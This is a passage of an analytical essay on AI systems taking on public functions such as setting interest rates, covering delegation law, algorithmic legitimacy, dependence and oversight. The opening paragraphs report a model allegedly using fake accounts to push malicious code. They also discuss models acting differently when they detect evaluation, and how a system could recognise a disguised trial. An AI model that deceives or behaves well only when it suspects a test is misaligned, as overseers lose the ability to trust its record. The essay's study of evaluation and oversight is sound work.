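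It is hard to establish whether a model that suspects a test behaves differently because of it. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have noticed that they were being evaluated. A legislature would face the same question after a successful trial. The system's good behaviour would be a reason to give it more power if training explained it, but would reveal little if the system had recognised the trial.

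A central bank could disguise a trial better than most evaluators can, by giving the system the same monthly data in the same format that it would receive if it were in charge. But the data would have to include the actual interest rate. If the system recommended 4% and the rate stayed at 3.75%, a capable system could infer that its recommendations had no effect. Deleting its record of past recommendations might not help, because it could work out what it would have recommended. The bank could avoid this problem by letting the system set the rate within a narrow band around the committee's choice, but this would test only how the system used a small amount of power.

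### May an agency lawfully rely on an algorithm?

Coglianese and Lehr examined whether American agencies could use machine learning to make rules as well as to inform them. Their simplest example is the system that controls traffic lights in Los Angeles. It determines whether drivers may cross a junction, and no official can really explain why a particular light turned red when it did. They also imagine a workplace safety regulator that simulates employers, lets them learn how to respond to possible regulations, and selects the regulation that best meets its goal. Zheng and colleagues later built a very similar system for taxes.

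Coglianese and Lehr argue that a mathematical objective easily supplies the "intelligible principle" that Congress must provide when it delegates power. It is harder to say whether courts would treat an algorithm like a private company. This matters because the Supreme Court in 1936 called giving regulatory power to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

They give three reasons why courts probably would not. An algorithm has no private interests, officials keep control because they can reject its rules or "pull the plug", and the algorithm resembles a measuring instrument. Food regulators who use a thermometer to decide how cold to keep fish do not delegate their authority to it. Similarly, a federal appeals court let the communications regulator rely on a private company's audience figures in its rules on who may own radio stations.

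The comparison with a thermometer is the least convincing part of this argument. A thermometer measures something that has a correct value, while the right interest rate depends on how much unemployment people will accept. Once officials have set that trade-off, an algorithm does in a sense measure which rate fits it best, but only if the objective includes everything that matters. The algorithm's developer also has many interests, even if the algorithm has none.

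Part of the legal analysis is also out of date. In 2017 courts usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which would have helped an agency that wanted to use an algorithm. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Judges would now decide for themselves whether a law that gives power to "the Secretary" lets the Secretary rely on a model. Coglianese and Lehr had allowed for such a change, and their constitutional argument doesn't depend on the old practice.

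Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so a system that produced a new rule whenever it received new data might need a new consultation or an exemption each time. An agency could instead adopt one rule stating that the algorithm's future results will apply. Coglianese and Lehr thought this might be legally problematic, because agencies must give reasons for their rules and can't do so for results that don't exist yet.

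Coglianese (2021) is more optimistic. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than today's agencies do, and that the mathematical properties of algorithms could make them "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". This is plausible where the alternative is an official who quietly replaces the legislature's goals with personal ones. But an algorithm follows the objective as coded, including any mistakes the programmer made, for example in handling unemployment figures.

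### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

A lawful arrangement can still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that others must obey. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He worries mainly that people may be unable to understand how such a system reaches its decisions, even if nobody is hiding anything.

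Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If a government's legitimacy depends on its results, and some group would achieve better results, that group should apparently rule. The same reasoning would favour algorithms wherever they outperform people. Danaher thinks results matter, but so does a procedure that people can understand and take part in. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

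One reply is that good results are enough for legitimacy. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people would not need to follow an AI system's reasoning, but they would need to be able to judge its record. This reply works fairly well for keeping inflation low, since most people want that and can see whether it happens, but poorly for redistribution, where people disagree about what a good result is. Estlund adds that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge.

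Another reply, from Coglianese and Lehr, is that people keep ultimate control as long as an official must sign each rule. Danaher objects that some systems rely on factors too complex to put into words, so the official may be unable to second-guess the system. The signature would then identify who is responsible without showing that anyone had exercised judgement.

A criminal case shows what meaningful approval might require. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they were warned about its limitations and did not let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this can work because judges can still form their own view of the defendant. A central bank's committee could preserve the same ability by preparing its own forecast and choosing a provisional rate before seeing the system's recommendation.

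Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions whether opacity is what makes government by algorithm illegitimate. He argues that secretive or incomprehensible government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of officials' obligations. An algorithm does not seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need a different argument against it. Even if he is right, the ministers who install an algorithm still owe citizens an explanation, and they cannot escape that duty by choosing a system that is unable to give one.

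How long this problem lasts depends on why people can't follow the system. Better tools may eventually reveal how today's models work. Rost is more concerned about a system whose reasoning people could not follow even with full access to it. No disclosure law would solve that problem.

### When officials can no longer do without the system

Human approval also loses its value if officials have no alternative to the system's advice. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread through financial authorities "by stealth" because it is cheaper and performs better, even where the authorities would prefer caution. A central bank that has used a system for ten years may have stopped training forecasters. The committee could still vote and the finance minister might still be able to issue an order, but neither would have an independent forecast to justify a different decision.

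Success would also create pressure to give the system more to do. Rost describes legislators who see it perform well and hand over another task, each time by a proper democratic vote. A crisis could speed this up, since people will readily approve an emergency measure that worked. Rost therefore wants the power to override the system to belong to people who can exercise that power without abilities that only the system has.

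Danielsson and Uthemann also ask who would be accountable when an AI system provides the crucial input for an official's decision. A bank challenging the decision might find that neither the regulator nor the judge could explain it. If the authorities and the banks all use the same system, they may also overlook the same weakness until it causes a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend running alternative systems from several suppliers, trained on different data. This would also help a rate-setting committee, since a disagreement between two systems would show its members where to use their own judgement. But Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large companies to dominate the market, so independent alternatives may be scarce.

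Authorities also need to know what happens inside those companies. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before a model is released, monitoring while it is in use, and investigations after incidents. Outsiders struggle to do any of these well without access to the developer. Bank regulators solved a similar problem by stationing examiners inside large banks, and in 2026 some AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in a comparable way.

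An evaluator inside a company may see how a model behaves in everyday work, which is especially useful if the model can detect formal tests. But the evaluator is there by the company's agreement and lacks the powers behind a bank examiner, whose regulator has a legal right to inspect the bank and can order it to change. A government that wanted an AI system to set interest rates would therefore need its own examiners who understood both monetary policy and machine learning.
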